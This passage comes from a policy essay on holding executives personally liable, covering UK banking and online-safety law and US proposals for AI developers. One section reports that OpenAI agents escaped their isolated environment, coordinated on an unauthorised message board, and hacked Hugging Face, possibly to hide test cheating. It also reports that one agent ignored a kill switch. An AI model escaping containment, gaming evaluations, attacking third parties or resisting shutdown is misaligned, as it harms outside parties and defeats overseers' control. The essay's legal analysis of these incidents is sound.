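The third point is a negligence test, so a manager who knew nothing can still be liable if she should have asked. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control. Regulators can fine a manager or ban her from the industry without going to a criminal court. FCA rules also forbid firms to pay these fines for their staff or insure against them. This removes the kind of protection that helped the directors of Boeing and Washington Mutual, although insurance can still cover legal costs.

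### The burden of proof that Parliament dropped

The original 2013 law was stricter. If a bank broke a rule, the manager in charge of that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. This reversed burden of proof would have helped a regulator with poor information, because the manager already knows what she did.

Banks disliked the new rules. In October 2014 British newspapers reported that two directors of HSBC's UK subsidiary were leaving over the personal liability the rules imposed. In April 2015 HSBC began reviewing whether to move its headquarters out of London. That October the Treasury announced that it would drop the reversed burden of proof. Parliament repealed it in 2016, before it had applied to anyone, despite objections from Labour and the Liberal Democrats.

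Ministers were about to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms, and argued that reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for those firms. That does not explain why they also dropped the reversal for the largest banks. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, said dropping it changed the process, not the substance, since managers still had to take reasonable steps. But a regulator that has to prove managers did not take those steps will bring fewer cases, particularly if the best evidence is in the bank's files.

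### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The 2013 law also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager of a bank to take a decision, or fail to stop one, that causes the bank to fail. The manager is guilty only if she knew at the time that the decision might cause the bank to fail, and if her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

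No prosecution for this offence was publicly known by the end of 2025. Prosecutors have had few opportunities, because hardly any British banks have failed since the offence took effect in March 2016. The best-known failure, Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm in 2023, began with a run on its American parent. Even in a clearer case, prosecutors would have to trace the failure to a particular decision, and banks usually fail after many decisions by many people. Not having seen the risk is also a defence, and most of the executives who damaged HBOS could have claimed it.

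### Thirty closed cases and two sanctions

The FCA was slow to start enforcing the regime. Compliance Monitor's *There are 13 enforcement investigations under the SMCR, reveals FCA* reports that after the first year only two of the 13 people under investigation were senior managers. The other 11 were, or probably were, certified staff. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports that after nearly five years the FCA had opened 34 investigations and completed one successful enforcement action.

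HSF Kramer (2024), a law firm, obtained later figures on senior managers through a freedom of information request.

| Senior manager cases at the FCA | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| January to October 2024 | 1 | 16 |

The FCA took action in two cases over this period and closed 28 without action, although the yearly closures add up to 32. Based on the figure of 28, a manager under investigation had about a 7 per cent chance of a sanction.

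An innocent explanation for this record is that many of the 28 cases may have been weak from the start. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, told a House of Lords committee that its enforcement staff had investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door". The chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wanted no more than a third of cases to end without action. The FCA has moved towards that target across all its enforcement work, which covers far more than senior managers. It closed 36 cases in 2025/26 and took action in 20 of them, compared with 34 out of 81 the year before, according to figures published by Linklaters. But a regulator can also raise its success rate by opening only easy cases, and the table shows that new investigations of senior managers almost stopped in 2024.

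Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was the first senior manager to pay a fine under the regime. In 2016 he had tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. The two regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, after a discount for settling, and he kept his job. Five years later the FCA decided to ban him from senior roles and fine him £1.8 million for approving a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1.1 million.

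The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, is closer to what the regime was designed for. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking, some for weeks. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to check that the main supplier and its subcontractors were ready. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines for the same failure. If a manager under investigation had a 7 per cent chance of a fine like Abarca's, the expected fine would be less than £6,000. But an investigation can also stall a career for years, which may frighten managers more than the fine.

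Several recent cases against chief executives have been about their candour with regulators. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) groups Staley's case with those of Kristo Käärmann, the chief executive of the payments company Wise, and Carlos Fuenmayor, who ran BancTrust. The FCA decided to fine Fuenmayor £99,600 for allegedly not reporting an American investigation and sanction, and he has taken the case to the tribunal. Failures of candour are much easier to prove than bad management, since the regulator knows what it was told. Punishing them helps an overseer that depends on companies for information. Before the 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody at Boeing faced a comparable personal penalty for leaving the FAA uninformed.

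### Has the regime improved conduct?

In a survey for a PRA evaluation in December 2020, about 95 per cent of firms said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. When the FCA asked for views before its 2025 proposals, respondents generally agreed that the regime was meeting its aims.

The official reviews relied mainly on what firms told the agencies that supervise them, and a bank has little reason to report that its managers are as careless as before. Praise from the industry carries some weight, because firms also complained about the cost and could have called the whole regime useless. But opinions cannot show how managers would have behaved without it. Banks came under the regime in 2016 and most other financial firms several years later, so researchers could in principle compare misconduct at the two groups in the years between.

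The reported improvement has a plausible explanation. A statement of responsibilities forces a bank to settle in advance who is in charge of what, and a named manager has a reason to ask for evidence before signing off a project. These benefits do not require many prosecutions, but managers must think that the regulator might one day act, and that belief could fade after a decade of very few sanctions.

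### The reforms of 2026

On 22 April 2026 the government announced that it would remove much of the regime's detail from statute and let the regulators decide what to keep. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) gives the reasons. Large firms had described carrying out thousands of annual assessments and seldom learning anything new from them, and some respondents considered the certificate a formality. Firms also had to revise statements of responsibilities when someone briefly covered a colleague's job. Ministers and regulators wanted to halve the administrative burden as part of a strategy for economic growth.

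The regulators published minor rule changes on the same day and larger proposals on 22 October. The table lists the main proposals.

| Part of the regime | Rule since 2016 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs | Regulator approves them first | No change |
| Heads of internal audit and chairs of risk committees at larger firms | Regulator approves them first | Firm vets them and notifies the regulator |
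| Other staff who could do significant harm | Firm certifies them every year | No certificate; general competence rules apply |
| Revised statements of responsibilities | Firm sends them to the regulator | Firm keeps them on file |
| Duty of responsibility | Applies to all senior managers | No change |

The regime covers about 139,000 people and costs firms £434.5 million a year, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). That is roughly £3,100 per person. The FCA expects the annual cost to fall by about 53 per cent, and ending certification would account for more than half of the saving. The PRA expects 43 per cent fewer applications for approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Final rules should follow by the end of June 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary bill. The bill had reached the committee stage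 in the Commons by late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) describes the two regulators as willing to lighten the burden even where they recognise that risk may rise. The FCA is still asking whether it should keep certification for some roles, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026).

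The change from approval to notification deserves more attention than its small share of the savings suggests. Approval is the only part of the regime that works before any harm occurs, and it does not depend on an investigation. It lets a regulator refuse a candidate it doubts, whereas under notification the regulator has to object after the firm has made its choice. The regulator also has good reason to care whether an internal auditor and the head of a risk committee are independent, because they are the people most likely to bring a chief executive bad news.

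### Lobbying or experience?

Financial firms pressed for these reforms. The government's list of respondents to its consultation has 54 entries, nearly all of them financial firms, trade associations or professional bodies. Only one, the Financial Services Consumer Panel, exists to represent consumers. In July, the law firm Simmons & Simmons told clients that the next round of rules offered "a real opportunity for strong advocacy", and suggested which requirements they might ask the regulators to drop.

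The regulators' legal duties also favour the industry. Since 2023 the regulators have had a secondary objective of promoting Britain's international competitiveness and growth, which the FCA cited to justify its April rules. Several firms told the government that the regime put off candidates for senior jobs, particularly Americans. That is harmful if it keeps out good managers, but some of those put off may be the people the regime was supposed to discourage.

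In a June 2026 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, the Labour peer Lord Sikka said the weakening of the regime was part of a wider dismantling of the reforms that followed the 2008 crash. Another speaker welcomed faster approvals and thought the bill's main fault was what it left out, such as financial education.

The two retreats from the original design have different explanations. The government dropped the reversed burden of proof in 2015, before the regime had started, so experience cannot have been the reason. The banks had opposed it, the government wanted to keep them in London, and the change made cases harder to bring. This comes close to meeting the two-part test for capture, although the harm to the public depends on how many cases a reversed burden would have produced.

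The 2026 reforms look more like correction. After ten years of annual certificates, hardly anyone had produced evidence that they prevented misconduct. The duty of responsibility and the regulators' powers to fine and ban managers would survive, and the FCA will extend the full regime to authorised cryptoasset firms. Even so, the method of judging the reforms favours cutting, because firms can count the hours they spend on certificates but nobody can count any fraud they prevent. A safeguard that works will therefore often appear not to be worth the time.

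The government could use a 2023 law to extend the regime to stock exchanges, clearing houses and credit rating agencies, but has no present plan to do so. Rating agencies, whose inflated ratings helped cause the 2008 crisis, therefore still have no named managers under the regime.

### Who answers for a bank's AI?

British banks and insurers now use AI to decide on loans and handle claims. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. It had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and that fear of personal liability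 might be slowing the tools' adoption.

The regulators told the committee that firms did not need a new senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects the focus to usually be on the chief operating officer, who is normally responsible for technology, but doubts that other managers could escape responsibility by blaming that officer. For example, the manager in charge of insurance claims would still answer for an AI tool that handles claims.

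Addleshaw Goddard illustrates the problem with an invented case in which a manager introduces a tool that tested well, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. Customers get a decision in two days instead of a month, and 95 per cent of them receive the same result as before, but the tool fails badly for the other 5 per cent. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally at fault, but says the present rules leave the question open. I think it matters how quickly she noticed. She has a good defence if she checked results every week and switched the tool off, but a much weaker one if she waited for complaints.

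In July the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, concluded that the regime comes under strain as systems act more independently. A manager may clearly be accountable for such a system yet unable to show that anyone had meaningful control over it. The review recommended more guidance on reasonable steps, according to Simmons & Simmons.

The FCA published examples of good and bad AI practice on 19 October. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA says managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and seek expert help where they need it. The FCA also found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who could stop them. But Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the document creates no new regulatory expectations. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David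 Rundle*, complains that it does little to clarify what the regulator wants.

Vague guidance makes a sanction harder to justify. TEPCO's executives benefited in court from the lack of an official tsunami standard, and a bank manager could similarly argue that nobody had told her how much testing was enough. Guidance that is too detailed could become a checklist that managers complete without thinking. As a middle course, one peer has proposed an amendment, described in Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]*, that would require every financial firm using AI to make an officer responsible for it.

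All of this concerns the bank that uses a model. The executives of the company that built it are outside the regime.

### Named managers at online platforms

The Online Safety Act 2023 applied part of this approach to social media, search engines and other online services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom does not approve managers or decide whether they are fit for their jobs. The Act holds individuals liable mainly through two groups of criminal offences.

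The first group protects Ofcom's access to information. When Ofcom demands information from a company, it can also require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offence, for example by giving false information, the named manager is guilty too unless he took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The more serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

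The second group concerns children. In January 2023, nearly 50 Conservative MPs threatened to rebel over the bill unless ministers made executives liable for failing to protect children, and the government gave way. The offence it agreed to is narrow. Ofcom must first find that a company has broken certain duties towards children and order it to put things right. The company commits a crime only if it ignores that order without a reasonable excuse. An officer who consented to the failure, connived at it or caused it by neglect is then also guilty, and can go to prison for up to two years.

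This sequence is fair to executives, because nobody can go to prison for misjudging a vague duty. But it also means they cannot be prosecuted for a first breach of the duty. If Ofcom never issues an order, no executive can commit the second kind of crime, however badly the platform treats children. The largest platforms pay fees that cover Ofcom's costs under the Act, though they cannot choose another regulator.

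### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

On 14 April 2026, MPs voted to extend executives' liability to cover intimate images shared without the subject's consent. *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that platforms would have 48 hours to remove such images, and that senior executives could face criminal liability if their companies failed to comply with enforcement. A fixed deadline is much easier to test than a duty to keep children safe, since a court only needs to know when the company received the complaint and when it removed the image.

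In the same debate MPs rejected a proposal to make developers of harmful AI chatbots criminally liable. The bill went back to the House of Lords without it and had become law by May. MPs were willing that month to make a platform's executives liable if their company failed to take down a known image, but not to make it a crime to develop a chatbot that turned out to be harmful. The chatbot offence would have needed a definition of harm and a decision about which of a developer's many choices had caused it.

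The Act also makes a company guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within his actual or apparent authority, as TLT's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains. A 2023 law had already made this the rule for economic crimes. Before then, prosecutors generally had to show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", which was difficult in large organisations. In 2018 a court dismissed fraud charges against Barclays partly because even its former chief executive had not had full authority over the deal in question.

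Under the new rule, a senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the business. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime. The rule should make companies watch their managers more closely, but it creates no new offences for the managers themselves. It could weaken personal accountability if prosecutors settle for a fine from the company. But prosecutors would still need to prove that a manager committed the offence to convict the company, so if they have a case against the company, they should usually have one against a person too.

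### Has any technology executive been prosecuted?

By the end of 2025 Ofcom had fined several companies under the Online Safety Act, but no technology executive was publicly known to have been prosecuted under it. The relevant offences were new, and the one about children applies only if a company has defied an order.

Prosecutors elsewhere in Europe have used ordinary criminal law against platform executives, and did not need a media regulator to act first. An Italian court convicted three Google executives in 2010 over a video of pupils bullying a disabled boy, but an appeal court acquitted them in 2012. French authorities arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024 and placed him under formal investigation for complicity in crimes committed through the service.

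A prosecution requires a defendant who is within the court's reach or willing to answer the charges. Most executives of the largest platforms live in the United States, whose extradition treaty with Britain covers only conduct punishable in both countries by a year or more in prison. Ignoring an order from Ofcom is not a crime in the United States. When Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its demands for information, the company refused to pay. A British bank's chief executive cannot refuse like this, because she needs the regulator's approval to keep her job.

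## Bills and existing law that could reach the executives of AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. (An agent is a program that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser.) No one at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anybody, and their environment was supposed to be isolated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, METR later reported that more than 1,200 of the agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 carried out the attack.

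Accounts of the attack's purpose differ. According to Semafor, OpenAI said the agents were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a congressional panel that they were looking for information about how OpenAI scored them, because they had been cheating and might be caught (Keith (2026), in *Panel*). On either account, the attack grew out of a task OpenAI had set.

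OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and said so publicly the next day. Those dates show when the company knew about the attack, but not whether any executive had reason to expect one. An attack in May may have been an earlier warning. Someone flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of malicious packages. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later linked that attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. The company had about two months to act on the warning before the Hugging Face attack if someone there made the connection in May. Otherwise, the RubyGems attack is weak evidence of what executives knew.

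Official inquiries followed. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a subcommittee hearing on 30 September and invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not attend. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's attorney general also opened an inquiry, and that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by 13 October.

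### Why the hacking law fits badly

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the incident. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession.

The replacement matters because liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, depends on the defendant's state of mind. The Act punishes some damage caused recklessly or even without fault, but only if the hacker first accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known those facts, but an executive who learned of the break-in a week later would not have known them when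 it happened.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, disagreed in part. He argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known what its agents might do (Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Kajunju's argument gets stronger with each incident, but it conflates knowing that agents can hack with knowing that they are about to enter a particular computer. An executive who knows only the first is normally reckless, unless a break-in is practically certain. OpenAI has notified what it calls "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities, so a prosecutor could argue that further break-ins were close to certain unless the company changed something. This argument would be stronger for an attack in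 October than for the one in July.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October to close this gap. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes separate standards for the two kinds of company involved:

- An operator, who runs an agent, would come under provisions of the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused hacking damage or loss.
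- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

The operator's standard is oddly worded in this summary, because software has no state of mind and cannot be reckless in the legal sense. It makes more sense in Hawley's own explanation, where he wrote that users should be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. A court would then look at what the operator knew when it started the agent.

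The words "had reason to know" matter most for developers because they bring in negligence. A developer could be guilty without having noticed what its agent could do. Hawley had earlier described a narrower rule, under which prosecutors could charge companies that *knew* their agents were capable of crimes (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The broader version would stop a developer from protecting itself by not testing.

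Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". MeriTalk's summary mentions operators and developers, but no clause on their officers. A company cannot go to prison, so without such a clause the threat would need another legal basis. The CFAA applies to "whoever" commits an offence, which includes people as well as companies. An executive might therefore personally count as an operator or a developer, depending on how the bill defines those words. Under general criminal law, someone who deliberately helps another to commit a crime is also guilty. That rule might cover a chief executive who knew what the agents could do and refused to pay for better isolation, but probably not one who never asked what they could do.

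Prosecutors could also try the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which courts can convict officers who had the power to prevent a violation. But courts developed it for offences such as selling contaminated food, mostly with light penalties, whereas many hacking offences are felonies that carry years in prison. Murphy's warning is therefore plausible for an executive who took part in the decisions, but doubtful for one who stayed out of them. Naming the covered officers in the bill would remove much of this doubt.

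The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences, so a state could act when the Justice Department did not. But these suits could only stop conduct, and federal prosecutors would still decide whether anyone faced prison.

Private claims are less certain. The CFAA already lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue, but it bars claims for the negligent design of software. That exclusion could block a suit accusing a developer of careless safeguards, unless the bill overrode it.

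### Other bills and California's AB 316

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hugging Face is an example of a third party, since it had not agreed to any terms of use for the agents that attacked it. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes the bill as meant to help people who have been harmed recover damages from developers. Neither account mentions claims against executives.

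An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal product liability law for AI. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue under it. The bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks raises questions of fairness. Durbin is leaving the Senate, so the bill will need a new Democratic sponsor.

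Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would let the government block a model if there was a near-term danger that the model would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do damage worth over $1 billion. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could seek one or suspend a model (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that it was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from an arbitrary ban, but the judge could not block a dangerous model if the Commerce Department was unwilling to ask.

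Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal most clearly targets individuals. He wants a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports. A prosecutor would have to prove that a system met the definition, which could be hard because the term is already used loosely. The White House, for example, calls AI in general "super intelligence".

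| Measure | Whom it would reach | Who could use it | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Federal prosecutors; US and state attorneys general | Announced 1 October 2026, pending on 9 November |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | People harmed | Draft, 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers | Individuals; US and state attorneys general | Introduced September 2025 |
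| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Commerce Department, through a judge | Private draft, October 2026 |
| AB 316 (California) | Anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI | Claimants in civil cases | In force since January 2026 |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not enacted by then lapses. Hawley and Murphy will still be senators and can reintroduce their bill. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship when Democrats take control, but that may not hurt the bill, because his fellow Republicans were its main obstacle. At the September hearing, most of them talked about competition with China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative commentary hostile to the bill, described it as unlikely to advance in this Congress but was less certain about the next.

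President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation in favour of voluntary commitments like the September accord, so for now lawsuits under existing law are the main way to hold a developer responsible. California's AB 316 helps claimants a little by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. As the website Humanoid Liability explains, defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care, that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it or that the claimant was partly at fault.

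AB 316 may change few results, since courts were already sceptical of the defence that an AI acted autonomously. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its website chatbot had told a customer, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. AB 316 also creates no new duty for executives. An executive who is sued personally could no longer blame the AI's autonomy, but could still raise other defences.

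### Five tests of the same breach

Applying the personal liability rules from food, banking and company law to the Hugging Face attack shows which facts about OpenAI's executives would matter under each rule, though none of the rules was written for a case like this.

**The Hawley-Murphy standard.** The first half of the standard is easy to satisfy, because OpenAI was testing offensive hacking, according to Semafor, and so must have known that its agents might be able to hack. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The agents got out of an environment meant to hold them, which suggests that the isolation was weak, but a reasonable safeguard can still fail. A court would need the results of any earlier attempts to break the isolation, the alerts from monitoring, and a comparison with what other developers did. It would also need to know who approved the set-up before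 it could consider an individual's liability. In any case, the bill could not be used to punish anyone for what happened in July, because the Constitution forbids criminal laws that apply to past conduct.

Under the **responsible corporate officer doctrine**, what an executive knew would hardly matter. OpenAI has since slowed some of its development, so its leaders evidently had the power to stop a training run. The obstacle is that the company must first have violated a law that does not require intent. A bill that members of Congress introduced within days of OpenAI's disclosure would have required companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice. That duty is specific enough to test, and Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch", so staff had to stop it by hand. If such a law were in force, the remaining question would be whether an officer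 could have fixed the switch in time. A warning like the one the FDA sent John Park about his Philadelphia warehouse would help to answer that, and the RubyGems attack could count as such a warning if the officer had been told about it.

Under the British duty of responsibility, a regulator would begin with a document showing which manager was in charge of the security of training environments. OpenAI has never had to file one. The regulator would then ask what that manager did between May and July. She would have a good defence, even though the attack happened, if she had commissioned an outside test of the isolation, read the result and ordered repairs, but not if she had assumed that the engineers would tell her about any problem. The emails and meeting notes that would show what she did are missing, and so is a requirement that the company had breached.

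**A signed safety certificate.** If the law had required Altman to certify before the run that the environment was isolated, the certificate would have been false. But he would have been guilty only if he knew it was false, so investigators would have faced the same problem as Richard Scrushy's prosecutors, who had to prove what he knew. A narrower certificate would have been more useful. If he had certified that a named team had tried to break out of the environment and failed, an investigator could have asked for the team's report and found out whether it existed.

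**The Delaware oversight duty.** OpenAI's operating company is registered in Delaware, so its directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the most serious risks. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in 2024, which makes it hard to argue that the directors had no monitoring system. Shareholders would instead have to show that the directors knowingly ignored a warning of illegal conduct or disaster. The minutes and board papers from May to July would show whether they received such a warning. OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so only employees, investors and its nonprofit parent can demand those papers as shareholders, and most of them have reasons to avoid a dispute with the company.

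On the public facts, none of the five would clearly make an executive liable for the July attack. Two fail because no law or filing existed for the executive to violate, and the other three depend on documents that OpenAI holds. But from 20 July on, the company knew that its agents could escape and attack strangers, so an executive who allowed another run under the same conditions would be at much greater risk of liability under every test that takes warnings into account.

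### Punish the executive or charge the company more

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol, argues for personal liability from his own experience in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026). He writes that American law already made him answerable for the safety of his products, and that the worry kept him awake at night. It pushed him to look for risks that weren't on any checklist and to make sure bad news reached him early. He points out that an AI executive can be held personally responsible for misstating revenue to investors, but not for releasing a dangerous system. Boeing's Dennis Muilenburg is an example, since his only penalty was for what he told investors.

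Tsetis would punish only leaders who released a system they knew posed serious risks, ignored or underfunded their safety teams, or hid problems from regulators and the public. He doesn't say whether the punishment should be civil or criminal. "Underfunded" would be hard to define in a statute, since any safety team could use more money. Ignoring a written warning and lying to a regulator are much easier to prove.

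His testimony is one man's account of a company that did well, and founders whose companies harmed people might remember the law differently. He also invests in Anthropic and xAI, which gives him an interest in public trust in AI, as he acknowledges. But he would lose money if liability slowed those companies down, so his investments do not obviously discredit him.

Other lawyers would make the company, not its executives, pay for all the harm it causes. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, develops the idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts that might hear the case. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages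 after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

Some invented figures show how this would work. A training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe worth $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million. The same carelessness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident. If the developer could never pay for the catastrophe, a court could charge it $1 billion in punitive damages when the minor accident happens:

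$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion

Before the run, the developer would then expect to pay $100 million, equal to the harm it expects to cause, and would spend money on safety accordingly. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of accident Weil has in mind. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The right award is hard to set because nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, and the award would differ a thousandfold between the two.

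Strict liability is useful when overseers are weak, because victims can bring the case themselves and need to find out much less about what happened inside the company. It also affects founders more than ordinary managers, because founders hold much of their wealth in the company's shares. It has less effect on an executive who is paid in salary and expects to leave before damages are due. Personal liability is most useful against that kind of executive, and when the company cannot pay the damages.

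Mandatory insurance could help with the second problem. The October panel discussed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. An insurer with its own money at stake would want to inspect a developer's safeguards. But the Act caps what operators pay, and a similar cap would give AI developers less reason to worry about the largest disasters.

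### Objections to personal liability

A failure at a large AI company may not be any one person's fault. One team trains the model, another builds the environment, a third watches for alerts, and executives decide how much time and money each team gets. All of them may have acted sensibly given what they knew. The British approach is to decide in advance who is in charge of each area, which works for organisational failures but less well if the danger was new to everyone. Speakers at the October panel warned against attributing criminal intent to a developer just because its agent did something unlawful. A law that required proof of negligence would be consistent with that warning.

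Companies and prosecutors may also pick someone junior to blame. In the Boeing case, prosecutors charged only Mark Forkner, a test pilot, and a jury acquitted him. The Hawley-Murphy bill could lead to the same result if its definition of an operator includes the engineer who starts the agent, because she would be easier to charge than the executive who set her deadline. Congress could avoid this by limiting personal liability to people with authority over budgets and releases, though a company could still dismiss the engineer.

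The objection about written warnings is harder to answer. If an email can be used to imprison an executive, staff may start raising problems by telephone, or through lawyers who can keep the conversation confidential. Investigators would then have less evidence, and the executive might be less well informed too. A legal duty to keep safety records would help, since a gap in them would itself be a breach. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluator Apollo Research, recommended to the senators that companies preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Fear of prosecution would not affect those records, but they would show what the agents did and not what managers had heard about it.

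Chris Painter, METR's president, said at the same hearing that agents do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor others (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). An executive could cite this to explain why nobody had noticed the message board. A prosecutor could answer that a company unable to watch its agents had more reason to check that they could not get out.

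Republican senators worried mainly that liability would slow American developers and help China. "What we don't want to do is fall behind China," said Joni Ernst of Iowa. Liability would do real harm if it frightened executives into cancelling useful projects, and research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act found some signs of that. It is less clear that companies would move abroad, because they would still want to sell to American customers, and Congress could make liability depend on where the harm occurs. HSBC threatened to leave London but stayed only after the government had dropped the reversed burden of proof, so its case does not show whether companies would leave if such a law were kept. No one knows how much slower a developer would become if its executives were liable only for ignoring warnings.

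RedState objects on principle to the Hawley-Murphy bill, comparing it to making a car manufacturer liable when robbers use one of its cars to get away. The comparison is fair when a criminal misuses an ordinary product, and courts would have to decide how far a developer must go to prevent that. It does not fit the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, and no third party was misusing them.

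### Evidence from employees and private suits

Enforcing any of these rules requires evidence from inside the company, and an agency that is captured, short of staff or uninterested will not look for it. Employees can supply it if the law protects them. When Kei Sugaoka reported a cracked reactor part at Fukushima, Japan's nuclear regulator revealed his identity to TEPCO, which in effect shut him out of the industry. OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in 2024 after press reports.

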